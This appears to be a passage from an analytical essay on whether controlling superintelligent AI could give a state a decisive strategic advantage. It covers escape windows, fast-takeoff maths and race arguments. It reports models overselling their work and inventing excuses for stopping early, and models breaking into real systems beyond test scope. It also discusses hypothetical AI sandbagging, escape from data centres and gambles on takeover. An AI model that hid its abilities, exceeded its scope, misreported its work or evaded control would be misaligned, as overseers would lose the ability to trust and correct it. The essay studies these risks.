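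The window exists only if the AI becomes able to win before it becomes able to escape, and there are some reasons to expect this. An AI that works for a government can draw on the government's money, soldiers and legal authority, while one trying to escape has to manage without them and keep its plans secret. Some military advantages might also come from narrow systems, such as ones that improve missile defence or submarine detection. These systems make no general plans, so they would have no reason to escape.

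For a general-purpose AI, though, escaping looks easier than beating a rival. To escape, it has to defeat one organisation's security from the inside, whereas beating a rival may mean defeating a state that has its own hackers and possibly nuclear weapons. The two tasks also require many of the same skills, so an AI that could break into a foreign defence ministry would have much of what it needed to break out of a data centre.

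The controller could even close the window by trying to use it. Suppose that, on an invented scale of ability from 0 to 100, an AI needs 60 to beat the rivals and 80 to escape from a locked-down data centre. The window runs from 60 to 80 while the AI stays locked down. But to beat the rivals, the controller has to connect the AI to weapons and military networks, and perhaps carry out plans that no human adviser fully understands. With that much access, the AI might need only 50 to escape, so at 60 it could both beat the rivals and escape from the controller.

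The controller would also have to know where the AI was on the scale. A sandbagging AI would look weaker than it was, so the controller might mistake an ability of 85 for 65. In September, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months. A war could easily last for months, and if AI was improving quickly, it might pass through the whole window before the war ended.

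Some researchers hope to keep control for longer by having people and weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones together. In one experiment on this idea, people working with AI assistants did better than people or the AI did alone. Finnveden doubts that the result will carry over to AI that is better than people at everything, because the people in the experiment were still better than the AI at some parts of the task. To supervise such AI, the weaker systems would need some other advantage, such as more computing power than the system they were watching.

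Finally, the controller has to stop in time, which would be easier after the rivals had lost than while they were still catching up. An actor who expects to win narrowly and then halt at the edge of the window is therefore relying on a good deal of self-restraint when competition makes it hardest.

### How controllable the systems of 2026 were

People who know current models well disagree even about how well the models obey ordinary instructions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), called most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models oversold their work and sometimes made up nonsensical excuses for stopping before a task was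 finished. The researcher acknowledged that often giving them difficult tasks probably made these problems more common or easier to see. Such behavior is an annoyance when an AI is writing software, but a usurper would have more reason to worry about an AI that reported success before it had finished.

Some evidence about hostile tasks comes from tests of hacking ability, in which developers switch off the safeguards that normally limit what a model will do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of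 recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems outside the tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

A would-be controller could find this partly encouraging. With the safeguards off, the models would attack computer systems. But they also attacked targets nobody had intended, and a ruler whose AI did this to a nuclear-armed neighbour would be in serious trouble.

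It is less clear what the incidents show about the models' goals. Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists the letter among the critic Nathan Calvin's complaints and reports that Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better. Misconfiguration has some merit as an explanation where testers had told the models that nothing was real, but it doesn't fit the Mythos 5 runs, because the institute had opened that connection on purpose.

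The incidents also show that a developer can take months to find out what its own models have done. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three of the four break-ins. The other happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, in records the first search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

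In March, before anyone had found the January break-in, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. The break-in happened during a test, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use. But weeks of public use are evidence of obedience in ordinary situations, and even Anthropic's record of the model's behaviour was incomplete.

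By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Other developers had similar trouble. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, pointed to hundreds of OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and thought Anthropic had avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck.

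Nobody has evidence of how an AI would behave during a real seizure of power or in the years afterwards. The nearest substitute is a judgement about whether present models would cause a catastrophe if they were misaligned. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, is METR's assessment of Anthropic's August report. METR's best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR thought the report was far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

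Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. METR had also based its agreement partly on limited capabilities a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

This doesn't give a would-be controller the reassurance they need. An AI that can't overpower anyone is fairly safe whatever its goals are, but it also can't overpower anyone on its owner's behalf. The actor in the calculation needs to know whether the AI would obey once it could overpower others, and by then its limited capabilities would no longer be a reason for confidence. The July models were safe mostly because they were not yet the kind of AI that p is about, so their safety is very little evidence about c.

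No one can count on capabilities staying limited for long, either. In August, Anthropic said that AI-driven self-improvement might start to become a problem when progress was twice as fast as before AI began speeding it up, and judged that this had not yet happened. METR examined this part of the case in November, after getting much more access to the company's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again supports the conclusion that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

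Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. An actor who puts c at 0.9 and one who puts it at 0.7 would make opposite decisions about the same AI, and neither can yet point to a measurement that would change the other's mind.

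## Decisive strategic advantage for an AI and for its controller

Even a perfectly obedient AI could gain for its controller only as much power as it was capable of gaining. People who hear the warning that AI could overpower humanity as a promise of power for its controller usually imagine control of the whole world. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* supplied the standard term for being able to take that much power, "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines as superiority, in technology and in other respects, that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

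Bostrom introduces "decisive strategic advantage" as something a project could have, meaning the people and machines with which a company or government tries to build AI. He asks whether one project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. Later in *Superintelligence*, when he explains how catastrophe might come about, the first superintelligence itself holds the advantage. It could then form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, and according to the orthogonality thesis that decision-maker could have almost any goals. Without the advantage, an AI with terrible goals would be one power among several, and the others might contain it.

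Readers easily confuse a decisive strategic advantage held by an AI with one held by its controller. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the chapter about projects, opens with the question of whether "one particular machine intelligence system" could gain the advantage, without mentioning the project.

Who would hold the advantage depends on whether the AI's developer controls it. Suppose a government builds an AI that could defeat every other power. The government has a decisive strategic advantage if the AI obeys, but the AI has it if it is only pretending to obey. The project's measured lead over its competitors would be the same in both cases, so Bostrom can reasonably discuss the race before settling who would benefit from winning it.

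### A warning and a promise

The ambiguity causes more trouble when people repeat the claim in a single sentence. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of an essay series about AI and national security, superintelligence "will confer a decisive strategic advantage militarily". The sentence doesn't specify who gains the advantage, so a reader worried about AI takeover can assume it is the AI, while a defence minister can assume it is the ministry.

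Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses" has been used to describe both an AI's advantage and its controller's. In January 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, he warned that such a country in a data centre might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) used the phrase for the kind of AI in which the company wanted the United States and its allies to have a large lead over China. In a June essay on AI policy, Amodei suggested that out of 100 million geniuses, 10 million could work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research, and so on. He thought that a nation three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

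The June essay also warns that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or companies, but a minister can accept the comparison with swordsmen and ignore this warning.

The AI and its controller would also need different things to dominate the world. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage depends on the holder's situation, because a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The holder's other resources matter too. If an AI let the United States dominate the world by building on American factories, alliances and military bases, it would not do the same for Somalia. An AI acting for itself might start with even less than Somalia has, so the warning that it could win anyway is a very strong claim about its abilities. A state that controlled the same AI could add its own resources.

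### Two arguments from 2024 for democracies to lead

Two essays from 2024 did much to spread the idea that democracies should race to build powerful AI. Neither uses Bostrom's term. The first, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, recommends an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it (the carrot). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better to give up competing than to fight a stronger opponent.

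Amodei gives a defensive reason for this. He sees no strong reason to think that AI naturally favours democracy, and he fears that it will make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. Even a temporary advantage might be enough to start with, but he hopes democracies could make it durable and bring about an "eternal 1991", in which the triumph of liberal democracy at the end of the Cold War finally lasts. He says this would be very difficult.

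Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, makes a military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He writes that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and that those who have it will completely dominate those who don't. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead, defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

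Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could therefore be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead was in the Gulf War. He thinks such a lead would probably be enough to disarm a nuclear power. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

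Aschenbrenner doesn't propose to conquer China, however. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for rules on safety and weapons. He also thinks the size of the lead matters enormously. A country two years ahead could slow down for six months to make its AI safer, but one only two months ahead would have no such margin, and even if it won, the victory would probably be pyrrhic.

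*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (Mateusz, 2025), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's. This is fair to Aschenbrenner's description, since a country that could disarm every rival without serious losses could presumably dominate the world. It is less fair to Amodei, because a coalition can have robust military superiority over a country that still governs itself, keeps its nuclear weapons and refuses the coalition's terms. Amodei's strategy depends on making refusal unattractive, which requires less power than making it impossible. But the "eternal" in his phrase "eternal 1991" is much closer to Bostrom's meaning.

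By 2026, Anthropic was describing the aim more modestly. *2028* predicts an ongoing contest with no point at which one side has conclusively won. It argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help democracies get favourable terms. Aschenbrenner expects much more from a lead of about that length, which he thinks could make a war as one-sided as the Gulf War.

### Four theses behind the race

To conclude that the United States should race for such an advantage, someone has to accept several separate claims. Mateusz distinguishes four:

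1. The theoretical thesis: it is possible to develop AI that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The beneficial hegemony thesis: other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to get that advantage first.
3. The practical thesis: the United States can build such AI in the present situation, and soon enough to justify the investment.
4. The race thesis: trying to build it is the country's best bet for making its values prevail, even if rivals react with hostility.

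According to Mateusz, people usually argue about the race thesis and give the others less attention. A catastrophe argument has different implications for each thesis.

The warning that an AI could overpower humanity gives the theoretical thesis its most direct support. If an AI could do this by itself, the necessary abilities are possible. But the thesis is that a superpower would have the advantage, which also requires that the superpower can direct the AI. If nobody could ever control an AI that strong, the thesis would be false even if the warning were true.

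The warning has almost nothing to do with whether American dominance would be good. Mateusz notes that people who think it would be good don't say for whom, though when pressed they usually mention democratic values or humanity in general. People who also warn about AI-enabled tyranny have given a reason to doubt that it would be good, because a country that could dominate the world might not stay a democracy for long. Mateusz makes a similar point with the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely.

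Some warnings unintentionally support the practical thesis. A scientist who warns that superintelligence may be five years away also implies to the government that investing in it could produce results soon. If the scientist adds that nobody knows how to align it, the practical thesis loses about as much support as it gained, at least among listeners who believe both statements.

The race thesis is about whether the United States would do better by racing than by doing something else. Finishing ahead of China wouldn't be enough to show that it had, since a race can leave the winner worse off than if nobody had raced. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that the strategy is against America's own security interests. He calls it a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either reaches the finish line. This is a powerful objection for anyone who accepts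 the warning in full.

A listener can still use part of the warning to defend the race thesis. If China will build superintelligence whatever America does, then the more powerful the technology, the worse it would be to come second. Mateusz finds this argument more common than the claim that racing is worthwhile even if it provokes China to race, but this argument requires evidence about China's intentions, which no argument about the power of AI can provide.

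Even people who share most of Aschenbrenner's picture disagree about whether to pursue a decisive advantage, and they could do so even if they agreed completely about how decisive it would be. *The Leopold Model*, a long response to his series, accepts, and says Aschenbrenner also accepts, that everyone loses if developers push ahead without properly solving alignment. It identifies the difficulty of alignment as a key point of disagreement, and expects the path he recommends to doom humanity too often.

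### Wrecking the world and winning it

Mateusz's main contribution is to show that someone can doubt the practical thesis and still believe that AI is dangerous. An AI might be able to take over civilisation, or badly destabilise it, but be unable to reliably reorder world politics in one country's favour without causing morally unacceptable harm.

For example, an AI that caused destabilisation by crashing power grids and starting a nuclear war would cause a catastrophe even if it destroyed itself, but neither the AI nor its owner would have dominated anything.

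The claim is harder to defend when the AI could take over. An AI that can reliably take over the world has a decisive strategic advantage by definition, and if it obeyed a government, the government would seem to have one too. Mateusz's distinction still holds in this case mainly because of the words "reliably" and "acceptable".

A warning about AI takeover can be justified even if the takeover would probably fail. Suppose anyone who tries to take over the world values success at 100 and failure at 0. A superpower that is fairly content with its present position might value that position at 80, so it should try only if its chance of success is above 80%. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month might value its present position at 2, so it should try if its chance is above 2%. If the chance is 10% for both, the AI will try and the superpower won't. Humanity then faces a 10%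 risk of takeover from a technology that is too unreliable for the superpower to use in a bid for supremacy.

Attitudes to risk could widen the difference. In *Superintelligence 7*, a session of Katja Grace's 2014 online reading group, a commenter responded to Bostrom's point that states are averse to risk. The commenter doubted that the United States, even when it alone had nuclear weapons, would have accepted a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI that wanted the resources of the wider universe might think the gamble worthwhile.

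The word "acceptable" matters because a democracy's voters, allies and laws would rule out some of the plans open to an indifferent AI. A ruthless dictator could use more of those plans, so Mateusz's doubts about American dominance don't apply equally to everyone America fears.

### Strong states that failed to impose their will

Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq to show that being much more powerful is often not enough. In each, the United States was stronger than its opponent by any ordinary measure but failed to get the government it wanted. Its advantage in those wars was also much larger than any it now has over China.

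Iraq is the most useful of the three examples because Aschenbrenner uses the same country to argue the opposite. In 1991 the coalition wanted to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and did so in days. In 2003 the United States wanted to replace the Iraqi government with a stable and friendly one. It took Baghdad in about three weeks, then spent years fighting insurgents. Its technology was at least as superior the second time, but its goal was far more ambitious. The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can destroy an army with few losses, but very little evidence that the winner can then decide how the losers live, since Saddam Hussein was still in power 12 years later.

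Mateusz's other example is North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, where between tens and hundreds of people live with stone-age technology. The islanders have met outsiders with violence, and Mateusz infers that even a technological gap this large is not enough to impose one's will without doing unacceptable moral harm. The example is weaker than it looks, because some of the islanders peacefully accepted coconuts from Indian anthropologists in 1991, and India now forbids visits, largely to protect the islanders from disease. India has little to gain there and has chosen to leave them alone, rather than trying to rule them and failing. Mateusz concedes some of this, noting that outsiders had no selfish reason to persist and that their methods of making contact probably deserve most of the blame.

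The example does show how much depends on whether the stronger party cares about the harm it would cause. A state that wanted the island and didn't mind killing its inhabitants could take it in an afternoon. An AI indifferent to killing people might be in the same position relative to all of humanity.

History also has cases where a small force did impose its will. In Grace's reading group, one participant proposed the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, because Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases and many local allies had also helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would find allies too. He suggested that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. The conquests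 led to centuries of Spanish rule, so they are better evidence than the Gulf War that superior strength can produce lasting domination. But so many of the conquered people died that no one who wanted to dominate without doing unacceptable moral harm could take the conquests as a model.

Someone who expects superintelligence can reply that none of these cases is very relevant. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States had more aircraft and money than its enemies, but its officials didn't understand local politics better than the people living there. A superintelligence might understand them better. It could work out which village leaders would keep a bargain, find insurgents without bombing their neighbours, and run a government good enough that fewer people wanted to fight it. It could also use machines where America used soldiers, whose deaths eventually turned voters against the wars.

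I find the reply convincing for an AI that is vastly better than people at nearly everything, but much less so for the first systems that give a country a military edge. Those systems might be excellent at designing drones but only moderately good at governing Kandahar. Mateusz also complains that people in these debates often start from "we know very little, so a lot may be possible" and end up assuming that whatever they want is achievable.

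The reply also implies a problem for a would-be controller, because an AI that could persuade hostile factions to accept a lasting settlement could probably persuade its supervisors to give it more freedom.

### Having an advantage and using it

The United States just after 1945 may have come closer to a decisive strategic advantage than anyone else in history. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes how several American hawks, including senior officers, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own nuclear force. The idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower objected to the number of deaths, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

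An early attack might not have worked. A member of Grace's group pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled it. The United States did not use its advantage to dominate the world, and the advantage shrank as the Soviet Union acquired bombers and missiles.

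Bostrom separates having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale includes willingness in the definition, arguing that a method an actor would never use can hardly count as decisive. The actor must have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. So the same weapon could give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy.

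Mateusz infers from America's restraint in the 1950s that the country probably wouldn't attack China to preserve a lead in AI. If America wouldn't use any of the strategies that AI made available, racing for them would be pointless. This goes too far, because an advantage can be useful without an attack, as when countries make concessions to stronger neighbours. Moreover, Eisenhower's objection was to the death toll, and a president whose AI could disable missiles without killing anyone might feel less restrained.

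### Grades of advantage

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word, "advantage", for very different amounts of power. Mateusz distinguishes several degrees, and the Gulf War suggests another between victory and rule:

| Grade | What the holder can do | What it still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power | Get better terms from rivals | Make them accept |
| Costly victory | Win a war, with heavy losses | Win without serious damage to itself |
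| Cheap victory | Disarm rivals with few losses | Govern them afterwards |
| Rule at low cost | Impose its will for the long run at an acceptable cost | Very little |

Anthropic's *2028* needs only bargaining power, since its stated aim is favourable terms. Amodei's 2024 strategy first needs bargaining power, backed by enough military strength that adversaries would rather join than fight. Aschenbrenner claims that the United States could win with few losses, though he would use that advantage to make a deal. For the deal to last, the United States must also stay strong enough to enforce it. Pimpale thinks that whoever could permanently halt rivals' technological progress while improving their own technology would eventually dominate the world, so the ability to win with few losses might grow into something like rule.

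People who hope that American values will shape the whole future need the power to rule everyone else with little loss, or something very close to it. Mateusz thinks that advocates of racing usually have this much power in mind, and that nobody in history has had it.

A catastrophe argument that ends in extinction or collapse doesn't require any of these grades, because the ability to destroy is enough. If the argument ends with AI in charge, the AI needs lasting power over people, but it doesn't have to keep the losses to a level people would accept. The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" can therefore appear in both the warning about AI and the promise to its controller, even though the promise also requires the ability to keep losses acceptable, which the warning doesn't mention.

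Fear of a rival also depends on these grades. A government that races only because it fears Chinese domination assumes that AI could give China the decisive advantage that Mateusz doubts it could give America. If AI can give either country only bargaining power or a costly victory, coming second would be unpleasant but would not end a country's independence. Mateusz worries that both countries would then have raced into something like the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, with more destructive weapons and neither side able to win.

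An actor has the least reason to race for an AI that is strong enough to wreck civilisation but would give its controller only more bargaining power. In the earlier calculation, an actor without rivals needed to be about 83% confident of controlling the AI. If bargaining power is worth a tenth of the prize in that calculation, and losing control would be just as bad, the loss is 50 times the prize and the actor needs to be more than 98% confident.

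## Fast takeoff and the promise of a lasting lead

Epoch AI, a research group, found that from January 2026 the best AI models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In most industries, a four-month lead would give a company a little bargaining power. Anyone who expects it to grow into dominance over every rival needs a reason, and the usual one is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within days to months. A fast takeoff is also among the main reasons to fear AI, because people would have no time to notice and correct their mistakes.

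### How an intelligence explosion would work

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people could, and Good concluded there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He thought the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

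Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit what Good left implicit, that the process has to repeat. Each AI designs a successor that is better at AI research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a loop that could run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, rather than a single program that rewrites its own code. The improvements from each cycle must add to the capacity to make more. By that standard, AI could do a growing share of the research without creating a sustained loop.

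Ord retells a simple version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling, the AIs doing this work run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. By the end of the fourth year, computer speed would be infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. The model would stop fitting reality before then, but it might fit well for long enough to matter.

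Real research also gets harder as it goes on. In one model Ord sets out, A is how efficiently AI uses a fixed stock of computing hardware, and A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). Here λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the work done, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and growth eventually outruns any exponential. If the values are swapped, the exponent is 0.8 and growth stays slower than exponential. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that Good's explosion may not follow if returns diminish or one part of the loop becomes a bottleneck, so his "unquestionably" was too strong.

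Ord adds the idea of generation time, the time each round of the loop takes. A finite number of rounds can produce only a finite gain, so infinite growth would require the length of each round to shrink towards zero. He thinks this is highly unlikely because most kinds of improvement take some minimum time. An AI can redesign the software around it in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

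He finds it more plausible that an explosion would pass through phases. Progress begins at the steady exponential pace of human researchers. As AI takes over their work, the growth rate climbs until the rounds can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a much faster exponential. Later it levels off near some ceiling. Such an explosion could still be dangerous. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year.

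### What a three-month lead would be worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them L months behind the other. If capability doubles every d months, the leader's AI is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower's:

| Doubling time | One-month lead | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | about 4,100 |
| 1 week | about 20 | about 8,000 | about 4.5 quadrillion |

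The lead is three months in every row. At roughly today's pace, that makes the leader's AI perhaps 19% more capable than a rival's, a gap the rival could close with more money or more chips. At one doubling a week, the leader's AI would be about 8,000 times as capable. Someone who is slightly ahead and believes in a fast takeoff therefore needs only to stay ahead until progress speeds up, without lengthening the lead.

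The formula also applies when the follower is a safety team. Suppose testers need three months to find out how a new system behaves. If capability doubles every week, the newest system will be about 8,000 times as capable as the one they tested by the time they finish their report. Anthropic took from January to August 2026 to discover that one of its models had broken into a real computer system. In those seven months, AI would become 1.5 times as capable with a 12-month doubling time, or 128 times as capable with a one-month doubling time.

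A takeoff fast enough to put rivals hopelessly behind would thus do the same to the leader's own overseers, unless oversight sped up too. It might, since AI can also do safety research. But Ord expects capabilities to grow faster than safety research or society's ability to respond. He adds that bigger jumps between models would deprive people of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful models do.

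In Solomonoff's example the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows even though the lead in weeks stays the same. Capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve becomes vertical. If the leader has t weeks to go and the follower is L weeks behind, the ratio is (t + L)/t. With a 13-week lead, the ratio is 1.25 when the leader has a year to go, 2 when it has 13 weeks, 14 when it has one week, and 92 when it has one day.

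These figures hold only if the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of capability. If it is proportional to the cube, the ratio with a week to go is only about 3.7, and if it is proportional to the power 1.5, the ratio is 196. Weaker feedback produces a larger gap because less of the growth happens in the final moments. Nobody has measurements precise enough to distinguish these growth curves in advance.

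### What the ratio leaves out

Whether a ratio of 8,000 would settle who wins a war depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo ratings and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct. Reliability is an even better example. If the leader's AI never fails at some task and the follower's fails once in a hundred attempts, the leader's average time between failures is infinitely longer, yet the follower's AI still succeeds 99% of the time.

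Many models of the explosion measure efficiency, so "8,000 times" may mean 8,000 times as many AI workers of the same quality. That would be an enormous advantage, but the workers would get in each other's way, so if λ is 0.5, research would go only about 90 times as fast.

Military power also takes calendar time to build, since it depends on factories, shipyards and test flights, and the leader is still only 13 weeks ahead. If the leader's AI designs a far better drone, the leader has about 13 weeks to build drones before the follower has a comparable design, whether the AI is 8 times or 8,000 times as capable. Cyberattacks and persuasion need much less hardware, so a fast takeoff could be decisive in those areas much sooner than in a contest of fleets.

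Followers can also catch up if growth hits a ceiling. Suppose capability doubles every week but stops after ten doublings, at about 1,000 times its starting level, and the follower's growth begins 13 weeks after the leader's. The leader reaches the ceiling in week 10 and stays about 1,000 times ahead for three weeks. Its advantage then halves every week until the two are level in week 23. Ord suggests that the ceiling might come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, among other things, and some of these limits could be well below the highest possible intelligence. To stay ahead, the leader would have to stop the follower before it caught up, and whether that victory could be made permanent is a separate question.

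### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

Some people think that a decisive lead doesn't require a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Looking at the last few centuries, Kokotajlo judged that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought 1939 Germany would probably have beaten the whole world of about 1910. If history runs 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it runs 100 times faster, about four months should be.

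Kokotajlo argued that a leading project could keep its lead without out-innovating the rest of the world combined, which the standard objection assumed it would have to do. The project can use every public discovery as well as the ones it keeps secret, so it can stay ahead while producing only a small share of the world's ideas. He didn't expect leaks to become 10 or 100 times more frequent. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance at 30% or more that a single project or AI could take over the world if it chose to.

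He meant this largely as a warning. He worried about a misaligned AI inside the leading project and did not expect a human group to take over. But a government that hoped to win could use the same calculation.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap is still three seconds. Public research is like a wind that pushes both cars. If it supplies 90% of the leader's new ideas, the gap in seconds shrinks.

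A takeoff fast enough to cut the lead a conqueror needs from 30 years to three would also tend to shrink an existing three-year lead to about four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the 20th century.

The same problem affects the table above, which keeps the lead fixed while the doubling time falls. Suppose published research makes everyone's progress 12 times as fast. Capability then doubles every month instead of every year, but a three-month lead shrinks to about a week, so the ratio between leader and follower is still 1.19. The leader gains only from the part of the speed-up it can keep to itself.

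Kokotajlo didn't abandon his conclusion entirely. He still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He also expected spying to speed up less than AI research. Christiano, whom he had taken to be an opponent, agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, though not that a company could. The mistake weakens the case for a lasting lead when discoveries spread freely, but much less so when a developer uses an unreleased AI to do secret research on the next one.

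### The Manhattan Trap

A developer whose AI rapidly improves itself in secret is also the developer most likely to lose control of it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this to argue against racing. They accept the race advocates' assumptions that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, fairly rational and mainly concerned with their own survival. They then work out what else those assumptions imply.

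To be decisive, the AI would have to undermine nuclear deterrence and beat whatever AI the rivals had by then, along with any plausible coalition against it. Katzke and Futerman argue that this requires an extremely rapid leap in capability. They allow that a front-runner might pull away gradually, but think it less likely because the losing states would see the result coming and could spy or attack long before it arrived, and because a gradually improving technology would spread across borders. Such a leap might happen if AI automated AI research.

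But they also expect control to be hardest during rapid scaling. Methods that work on one system may fail on a system orders of magnitude more capable, and researchers would have very little time to invent new ones. Competition would draw people and money away from the problem. The consequences of failure would also be worst, since an AI able to overwhelm the armed forces of great powers could overwhelm the state that built it.

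In the earlier calculation, the value of trying to build such an AI was p × (6c − 5), where p was the chance that it was attainable and c was believed controllability. Suppose an actor starts with p at 0.1 and c at 0.9, then comes to believe that a fast takeoff is coming. That might raise p to 0.6 but lower c to 0.8. The expected value would fall from +0.04 to −0.12, because the actor would now consider the AI too hard to control for the attempt to be worthwhile, even though it seemed more attainable.

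The argument is weaker against an actor who is very confident of keeping control. Katzke and Futerman argue that rapid scaling makes loss of control more likely, but they take no position on how likely it is. An actor could accept their point and lower its confidence from 99.9% to 99%, and this calculation would still favor going ahead.

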